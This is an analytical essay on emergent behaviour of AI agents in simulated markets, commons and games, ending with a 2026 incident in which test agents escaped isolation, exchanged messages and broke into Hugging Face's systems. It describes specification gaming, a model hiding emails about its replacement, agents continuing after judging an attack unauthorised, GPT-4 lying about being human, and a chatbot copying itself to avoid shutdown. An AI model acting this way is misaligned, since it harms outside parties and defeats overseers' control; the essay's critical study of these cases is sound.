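Programs built on language models need far less time to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in repeated markets, using written instructions and a record of earlier periods. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose, and the researchers found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

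The Q-learners started with no knowledge of markets, whereas a language model was trained on a great deal of text about pricing. It may have picked up a habit of avoiding price wars from that text, in which case the high prices need not come from the interaction. To test this, one could pair each model with a scripted rival that always charges the competitive price. A model that kept its own price high against this rival would be following a habit that reduces its owner's profit.

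The instructions, like the Q-learners' reward, specify what the owner wants. But an owner could try several harmless-looking wordings and keep the most profitable, which might well be the one that leads to the highest prices. A regulator who read that wording would find no mention of an agreement between rivals.

Later work goes beyond two firms that each choose one price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. The firms could not communicate directly, but they divided the market, each concentrating on certain products. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Affonso of online platforms and their sellers. Each side independently learned to exploit biases in customers' AI shopping assistants, and the two sides' strategies reinforced one another at the customers' expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects*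 (2026) studies markets in which competing firms use different language models. The 2020 experiment, which used two identical learners, left this case largely open.

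## Small worlds of language-model agents

The language models that set prices had done most of their learning before the simulation began. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of text, and in most simulations its network then stays fixed. A written prompt gives each agent the rules of the world and its goal, if it has one. At every step, the program adds to the prompt what the agent can see and a short record of recent events, and the model replies with text naming the agent's next action. If an agent behaves differently later in the run, the cause is usually a change in its prompt.

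Four of the five sources of surprise remain. An instruction can leave a loophole just as a reward can, and reasoning models have exploited some. Simulators still have bugs, and agents with sound individual goals can still ruin a shared resource. Artefacts may even be more common, because agents' performance depends on how the program describes the world to them. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, found that agents foraging on a grid collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed nearby objects by coordinates as when it showed them on a text map. Stalled learning matters less because the agents are usually not training during the run.

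Unlike the two foragers, whose tables started with only zeros, a language-model agent can recall its training text. That text includes stories about survivors fighting over food, textbooks on game theory, and papers about the experiments that researchers now repeat with language models. The agent may act out a familiar story or reproduce a published result, and an observer could mistake this for behaviour that arose in the simulated world.

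### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language-model agents with no leader would settle on a shared name for something. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt listed an agent's last five rounds, including its partners' choices, and described a game between two players without mentioning a group.

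All four models the researchers tried reached agreement, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

To see how this happened, the researchers gave agents only two letters, Q and M. After a match, an agent running on Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to the other letter 97.3 percent of the time. These two habits alone would never produce agreement, because when an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M and both switch, the group still has as many of each as before. Agreement must come from the exceptions and from how agents act when they remember a longer, mixed record.

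The exceptions favoured M. With an empty memory, an agent chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, a difference from half that chance could explain. By the third round it chose M 56.3 percent of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 percent. As M became more common, agents met it more often in successful rounds, which made it more common still.

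This bias belongs to the individual model but appears only with certain histories, which the group supplies. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe it as a collective bias that can arise when individual agents have none. Their description is true of agents with empty memories, but they measured the lopsided choices by giving a single agent a particular history. A developer who tests a model only at the start of a conversation would miss the bias.

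The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these committed agents needed to change the group's choice ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. (Experiments with people have suggested about 25 percent.) The lowest figure was one agent in a group of 48, and the highest was 16 in a group of 24. These two results are not strictly comparable, because the 48 agents remembered only three rounds and so would forget the old letter sooner. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

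### Did the models know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that all players would end up making the same choice.

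Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the code makes agreement almost inevitable, because it narrows an agent's list of names to the last one that matched. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that this rule is standard in naming games and that early matches can even delay agreement, because different pairs settle on different names. Their agents occasionally switched to a different letter after a match, so the code cannot have forced every choice.

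The reply reports that every model, when questioned, answered that it was facing a single opponent, so the agents are unlikely to have been following a remembered account of how populations converge. An agent that had simply memorised the best move also wouldn't give up an established letter because a few others kept using a different one.

Recall may well explain why agents repeat a successful choice, but it is a poor explanation for why M beats Q, or why different models favour different letters. The groups still reached a biased agreement when the researchers rewrote the prompt as a list of facts and as a narrative, and when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings. Barrie and Törnberg rightly point out that new labels do not hide the structure of the game, but that structure gives no reason to prefer one label over another.

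The agents sometimes accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, although the prompt called the game a partnership and told them to maximise their own points. This may reflect general recall of training text, since texts about games mostly describe contests. Flint Ashery and colleagues also accept that recall could spoil other experiments. When they asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.

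### Attacks in an empty world

Masumori and Ikegami's simulation is modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programmed agents gather food on a grid. Agents in the new simulation run on language models and use energy with every action. They can move, stay put, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes the rule that an agent dies when its energy runs out, but no instruction to stay alive.

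In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The researchers repeated the test with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they instructed a single agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps, either by a safe route or across a poisoned area where it would "die soon".

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
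|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They suggest that models learn ways of surviving from human writing, which describes many. On this account, GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because it no longer treated the threat as serious.

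The model may instead have been continuing a familiar story. The prompt mentions dying and killing, offers a starving agent a victim, and asks for its "thoughts and feelings". One agent apologised to its neighbour, explained that it needed energy to survive, and announced its attack, as a character in a survival story might. Calling the situation a game changes the story the model is continuing. Under both accounts the behaviour comes from the training text, but their predictions differ. If the model has a lasting preference for staying alive, that preference should show up across situations and wordings.

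The table is weak evidence for a single preference of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, but it gave energy away in 83 percent of its trials, which shortened its own life. Only GPT-4o clearly put its own survival first in both experiments.

Refusing the poisoned route is also hard to interpret. The warning did not make clear whether the agent would live long enough to collect the treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might have hesitated too. In the other experiment, an attack could only postpone death. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so 20 units last about 20 steps, and killing the neighbour adds at most another 20.

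The samples are very small. The percentages and their reported spread imply six trials per model with each prompt in the two-agent test, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. Judging by the paper's own table, its text also reverses the direction of the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its claim that larger models are more aggressive does not fit GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which ever attacked.

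Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for attacking and saw similar behaviour, but the prompt still included the possibility of death. A stricter test would replace energy with points and death with the end of the agent's turns, keeping the arithmetic the same. If the attacks stopped, the wording about energy and death was probably causing them.

The same caution applies to their claim that agents reproduced because of an intrinsic drive. At each step, the prompt offered six main actions, including reproduction. An agent that had enough energy and picked at random would reproduce about once in six steps. The researchers would need to compare their agents with a random one before attributing the population growth to a drive.

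### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a limited resource, as did the foragers that stripped their apple trees. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. From a full lake, each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. If each took 12, the lake would be empty in the third month.

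Most of the 15 models did badly, and several emptied the lake in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. When the researchers added a newcomer that acted only for its own profit, that share fell to 33 percent. These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models.

The models' performance depended on how the problem was worded. Piatti and colleagues wrote two other versions of the fishing scenario with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river. The models did better with the fish. The researchers suggest that the fishing version is easier because it has only one quantity to track, while the pasture has both grass and sheep. Familiarity could also have affected the results, but it is not obvious in which direction. The shared pasture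 comes from Garrett Hardin's account of the tragedy of the commons, which ends in ruin. A pasture version that asked directly how much grass to take would help separate the two explanations.

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved the results considerably. It was meant to encourage universalization, a kind of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which reproduces the wording, the sentence also stated the limit above which the stock would shrink. The agents may have behaved better because they didn't have to calculate that limit themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its version for this reason. It also removes the monthly discussions, which had reduced overfishing by 21 percent in the original experiment.

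Newer models have done better in similar games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), five of six models lasted all 12 rounds when the agents had equal power. When one agent had more power than the others, survival instead depended closely on how much that leader took (a correlation of −0.93), and hardly at all on how well the model could reason about the game. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could safely take, but its groups collapsed within two rounds. The correlation is only a rough guide because it covers six models, but it suggests that knowing the safe amount is not enough for a group to survive.

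Some of the improvement since 2024 could be memorisation, because GovSim's code and results have been public since then and newer models may have trained on them. A simple check would be to change the regrowth rule so that the safe catch falls from 10 tons to 5. A model that had only memorised the old answer would keep taking 10.

### Voting on who has to leave

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added hunger and laws to the lake. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and draws on its savings if it catches less. An agent whose savings run out leaves for good. The agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents, or expel an agent.

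Rehm tested eight newer models, with five runs of each. When fish were plentiful, groups without laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent for groups that could make laws. The difference could still be due to chance after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The 52.5 percent figure is close to GPT-4o's result in GovSim, but GovSim's agents could not starve, so the similarity is not evidence that models have stopped improving.

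In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can yield only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Even with laws, only one run in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling somebody, but across all versions of the game they passed only 1.6 percent of expulsion laws when the ballot named the agent to be expelled. A shared starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, usually without expulsions. When the lake is managed well, the shortfall is at most 7 units per round, or 84 over the whole game, so the reserve can cover it if the agents pass a law to share out the reserve.

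Rehm then took one expulsion law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on it under different conditions. Only 8 percent of votes were in favour when the law took effect at once and the ballot named the victim, compared with 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference, although most of them described the expulsion correctly in their own words.

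The agents' apparent survival instinct depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to support their own proposals when the victim was another agent. For example, Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85 percent of the time when the law expelled another agent and 3 percent when it expelled the proposer. But in a controlled vote on a fixed law, changing one sentence of the prompt raised support for an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Reminders of a duty to the community were especially effective at raising this support.

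People's choices also shift with wording, so this does not prove that the models have no preference for staying in the game. But a single prompt is weak evidence of how strong that preference is. A researcher using only one of Rehm's sentences could have reported that agents try hard to survive or that they readily sacrifice themselves, depending on the sentence.

### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent

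The October 2026 report *AgentGarten* returns to the hide-and-seek game in which agents started building forts after about 25 million games and using ramps after about 100 million. In this version, both players run on GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained OpenAI model. One hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker takes its turn. Both see only first-person images, which a second neural network draws from the simulator's geometry. They act by writing short Python programs.

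The agents learn by keeping notes. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review what they did and saw, and add lessons to a written playbook, initially empty, for the next round. By the fourth round, after at most 20 games, a hider had moved a panel to block an entrance. By the tenth, after at most 50, a seeker had carried a ramp to a wall and climbed over. In another game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

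Dividing 25 million games by 20 would not give a meaningful measure of efficiency, as the report acknowledges. OpenAI's 2019 agents started with random networks and had to discover that objects can block a view or be climbed. GPT-6 Astra had already learned about walls and ramps from its training data, and the count of 20 games does not include that experience. The new agents' task was harder in one respect, because they worked from images while the 2019 agents received the positions of visible objects directly. The games also differ, since the original had up to three agents on each side, all moving at once.

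The strategies overlap only in the use of shelters and ramps. The report doesn't describe agents locking the ramps away or riding on boxes ("box surfing"). The agents may have played too few games to discover these strategies, or this simulator may not allow box surfing, which depended on a particular oversight in the original.

GPT-6 Astra may well have recalled the use of ramps from the 2019 experiment, which is well known and was probably covered in its training data. The researchers do not report asking the model whether it recognised the game. They print the instructions for four other simulated worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so readers cannot tell whether the prompt hinted at what the ramps were for. But the seeker could not have recalled how close to the wall this particular ramp had to be, so its second attempt is better evidence of learning within the simulation than its initial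 decision to use a ramp.

It is also unclear how much the playbooks helped. The hide-and-seek results come from one recorded run, and the report doesn't compare them with results from agents that played as many games without notes. A first success in the tenth round could be partly luck. In another world, an agent driving a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 over four rounds, with one attempt per round, so scores can vary widely between attempts.

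Box surfing would make a good test for recall. Researchers could put the language model in a simulator where an agent standing on a box cannot move it, without mentioning the earlier experiment. An agent trained from scratch would have no reason to keep trying to ride the box, because it would never work. If the language model climbed on and tried to steer the box towards the hider's shelter, the idea would almost certainly have come from its training data.

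## What carries over to larger systems

Most people who study toy worlds hope to learn about larger systems. Someone who has watched a simulated boat circle a lagoon may expect software agents to do something similar. That expectation can involve four separate claims: that such a failure can happen in a larger system, that the same mechanism would cause it, that it grows or shrinks as systems become more capable, and that it will happen often. Toy experiments can support some of these claims much better than others.

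### Four claims

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but only in the kind of system it came from. The boat race does not show that a language model can fail in the same way, though it gives researchers a reason to look. Theoretical results sometimes apply more widely. For example, the proof that nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable does not depend on the size of the agent.

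Showing what causes a behaviour requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause and nothing else. For the forager that keeps retrieving the same apple, the experiment could reward only the first pickup. Applying the explanation to a larger system also requires checking that the system has the parts the explanation depends on. The German petrol-station data did not allow this check, because the economists could not see whether the stations' software learned by trial and error.

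To find out whether a failure grows with capability, researchers need to compare several agents of different ability in the same world with the same reward. Comparing only two could mislead if the behaviour changes suddenly, or reverses, at an ability level between theirs. Researchers also have to measure the outcome the designer wanted, not just the written reward.

Claims about how often agents exploit loophole are the hardest to support, because they require a fair sample of real systems and tasks. Suppose an agent exploits a loophole in 30 percent of the tasks that contain one. If one real task in 50 has a loophole, the agent will exploit one in 0.6 percent of all tasks. If one in five does, the figure is 6 percent. A test in which every task has a loophole can measure only the 30 percent. Published case reports don't show what share of real tasks have loopholes either, because researchers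 seldom write up projects where nothing odd happened.

### Stronger agents and bad rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to measure the effect of capability. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, others measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, using networks whose size varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

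With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. Four of these cases showed what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, in which the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size and the true reward fell suddenly.

In one of the traffic tasks, the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. The policy controls cars that must join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

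An invented example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has to travel 10 kilometres. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 90 kilometres an hour and take 6.7 minutes. If it stops, the others can travel at 100, which raises the average speed to 95. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average journey time rises to 8.6 minutes. The stopped car's speed can't fall below zero however long it waits, but every extra minute adds to its journey time. Stopping seems easier to learn than merging, so it is not obvious why only the larger networks did it.

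Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each in a single simulator. In Riverraid, longer training at first improved both the proxy and true rewards, but the true reward later fell. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more widespread testing for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. The proxy reward hardly changed in these last two experiments, so the agents had not become better at exploiting it. They may have moved between policies with similar proxy rewards.

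The sudden changes make testing harder, because a developer who had tested only small networks would have expected larger ones to merge too. The researchers tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each of their detectors did little better than guessing on at least one task.

These results are old and don't establish a general law. All four phase transitions came from two simulators, and three of the four transitions were in traffic. Whether some of the results count as failures also depends on what one regards as the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward penalised this because early restrictions are politically damaging, but some voters might have preferred it. In the diabetes simulation,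 larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but increased the bill, and the true reward counted only the bill.

Four of the flawed proxies did no measurable harm. Under one of them, which rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. The researchers had planned the flawed rewards, but some agents also found an unplanned bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

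### Gaming in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested such models in eight settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026). They count a high-scoring action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it, a definition that requires no assumptions about what the model wants.

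In one setting, the model has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The automatic check covers only the answer's format, so a model can pass by inventing an answer. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Two programming settings include a test with a wrong expected result, so a correct program fails it. In two multiple-choice settings, the model is told that a wrong answer or a harmful action will score well.

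In the other two settings, the researchers measured whether a customer-service model withheld its rating link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones, and whether an email assistant hid a message recommending its own replacement more often than one recommending a different tool's replacement. Without these comparisons, an assistant that ignores many emails might appear to be protecting its position.

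All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking is dated.

The more lasting result comes from four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 percent. Averaged over the settings, the increase was 301 percent for coding tasks and 43 percent for the others.

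Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without the extra training had more trouble with complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, and sometimes could not get far enough to cheat. Comparing only the runs in which both models reached the empty file would help separate the two. The researchers also could not determine whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had encouraged a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

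Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

When the researchers told models to skip a task they could not solve, invented answers to the empty file fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, for which they fell to 7 percent. Prohibiting the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made less difference in the programming ones. Developers can only prohibit exploits they have thought of, so such prohibitions would probably help less in ordinary use.

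The researchers built an opportunity to game the task into every setting, so these rates don't measure how often models game real tasks. The sales results also come from running one prompt 100 times per model. Their error bars reflect how much a model's behaviour varies on that prompt, not how it would handle a different set of sales emails.

### Common sense and new loopholes

Dharna and colleagues argue that common sense does not prevent these failures. The agent steering the boat had no concept of a race, but foundation models, meaning large models trained on very broad data, have absorbed much of this kind of knowledge. They still exploit flawed rewards, and their knowledge can help them find flaws that simpler agents would miss.

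The best case for this argument is an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained in 2024 to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The researchers added a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress, and the agent found the Oracle in 40 percent of games, which was unprecedented.

Watching the games showed that the agent never went down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a creature called a yellow mold and ate it. This made its character hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success because it checked only for the Oracle's image next to the agent.

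Earlier learning methods had not found this loophole. The researchers suggested that the language model's guidance had made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, a foundation model amplified an old failure, but other differences between the methods could also explain the result. A better test would be to train the same agent with and without the additional reward and count how often each version ate the mold.

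In a system called ACES, the failure came from two language models working together. One wrote programming puzzles, and the other labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the system could build a varied collection. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels, so the collection looked varied when it was not. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model, which also supports their explanation.

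Another case from the same collection partly contradicts the idea of amplification. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of people and then by reinforcement learning. The agent found a way to make a useless item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted the item. A version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not do this, probably because it had seen many examples of people crafting basic items properly.

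Greater capability therefore seems to make agents more likely to exploit a loophole that is hard to find, as in NetHack. It may have the opposite effect when the intended task is the hard part, because a stronger agent can do the task without the loophole. This would fit the earlier grid worlds, where larger networks made agents fire more in one game and hunt together more in another. It also suggests that results from one task will not reliably predict the direction of the effect in another.

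### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a given weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were meant to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

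METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with help from Redwood Research.

The agents already had a shortcut for producing the flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists both among the reasons that agents gave in their written reasoning, and says that finding out how the scorer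 worked was the most common. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, so these judgements are less certain than the counts might suggest.

The incident resembles the toy cases in three ways. The testers used a score as a proxy for what they wanted to measure, and OpenAI compares the incident to the boat race. The agents also exploited flaws in the surrounding software, as the box-surfing seekers exploited the way their simulator handled movement. Finally, agents that shared discoveries achieved things that no single agent could have, so testing one agent in isolation would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

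Impossible tasks seem to have mattered too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The seekers in hide-and-seek faced a similar problem once the hiders had sealed their fort, because ordinary chasing no longer earned any reward.

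A toy agent learns from the reward it actually receives, so a useless habit tends to fade. The agents that carried out the break-in, by contrast, were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer, and nothing in the test corrected it. The break-in did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained a flag. Under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, submitting a flag obtained by a shortcut would count as specification gaming, but the break-in itself would not.

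Their earlier training is closer to the toy experiments. In its own review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some had earned a reward. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside investigators looked only at events between 7 and 13 July.

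Some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then continued. The toy experiments have no equivalent of this, because nothing in a forager's table of estimates corresponds to permission. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which a forager rewarded only for its own food would have no reason to do. But several of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

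The consequences also differed. When the hide-and-seek agents pushed a ramp out of their world, the next game began with a new ramp, but the agents in July reached the computers of a company that had no part in the test.

One incident cannot show how often similar incidents happen. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this one an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. In a later test, the company found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they used the software and instructions from its public product.

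If 2 percent of agents attempted an intrusion before the change, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 5,000 doing so, or 200 in a million similar tasks. Parts of the behaviour were also less unusual than "outlier" suggests. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and METR mentions reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

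### Stories and staged worlds

Sceptics have good reason to distrust how people describe such events. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares two popular stories with the records of the original experiments. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites. They gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. In the popular story, GPT-4 itself decided to hire the person, and lied about being a robot.

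GPT-4 did produce the lie itself, claiming to have a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues, who also describe the researchers' help, call this the model's choice. The essay's simpler explanation is that the training text includes many complaints from visually impaired people about these puzzles, so the claim was a likely way to continue the conversation.

In the other story, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid being replaced, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took as evidence that such systems want to survive. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue a goal "at all cost". They had also given it an email saying that the company would shut it down for pursuing that goal, with enough detail to suggest how it could copy itself. The copying may therefore reflect the setup rather than a wish to survive, and the same may be true of the attacks in the world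 without food.

Ann Dooms, a mathematician writing for the Brussels university VUB, makes a similar objection to accounts of the Hugging Face incident. One podcaster described the agents as "AI civilisations" with secret messages and acts of self-sacrifice. Dooms argues that OpenAI encouraged such language by describing its models as if they had gone rogue, and that the drama distracts people from serious technical mistakes. In her view, the agents had no malicious intentions and operated under a scoring system that failed to detect and penalise harmful actions.

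Dooms's correction is useful, but it doesn't fully explain the break-in. She writes that the undesirable actions improved the agents' score, whereas OpenAI reports that the break-in did not. Her explanation better fits the earlier training, where some similar actions did earn a reward.

A broader objection to toy worlds is that a failure in one mainly shows that its designers knew how to produce it. Researchers choose the world, the reward, the settings and when to stop. Leike and colleagues put a known flaw into nearly every gridworld, Pan and colleagues deliberately misspecified their proxy rewards, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave every model a chance to cheat.

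The fact that researchers build these flaws deliberately is a strong objection to any claim about how often such behaviour occurs. It is a much weaker objection to claims about mechanism, because researchers can remove a flaw they built and see whether the behaviour stops. Staged environments also don't always produce what their builders expect. Four of the nine misspecified rewards in Pan and colleagues' study did no measurable harm, and nobody planned the Riverraid bug or the box surfing.

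Researchers can also test a mechanism without deciding what an agent wants, as the whisky gridworld showed. They could similarly test the competing explanations for the Hugging Face attack. They could rerun the test in a sealed environment, with a simulated company in place of the real one, and tell half the agents exactly how the scorer worked. If uncertainty about the scorer caused the attack, those agents should attack much less often. If the search for answers was the main cause, knowing how the scorer worked should make little difference as long as the agents still needed the answers to score. Other versions could remove the impossible tasks or the means of exchanging messages, one at a time.

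Even a system without desires can do harm. In the Quanta Magazine essay, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls for rigorous methods instead of "improv games". But she also warns that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects even if they are only playing a role.
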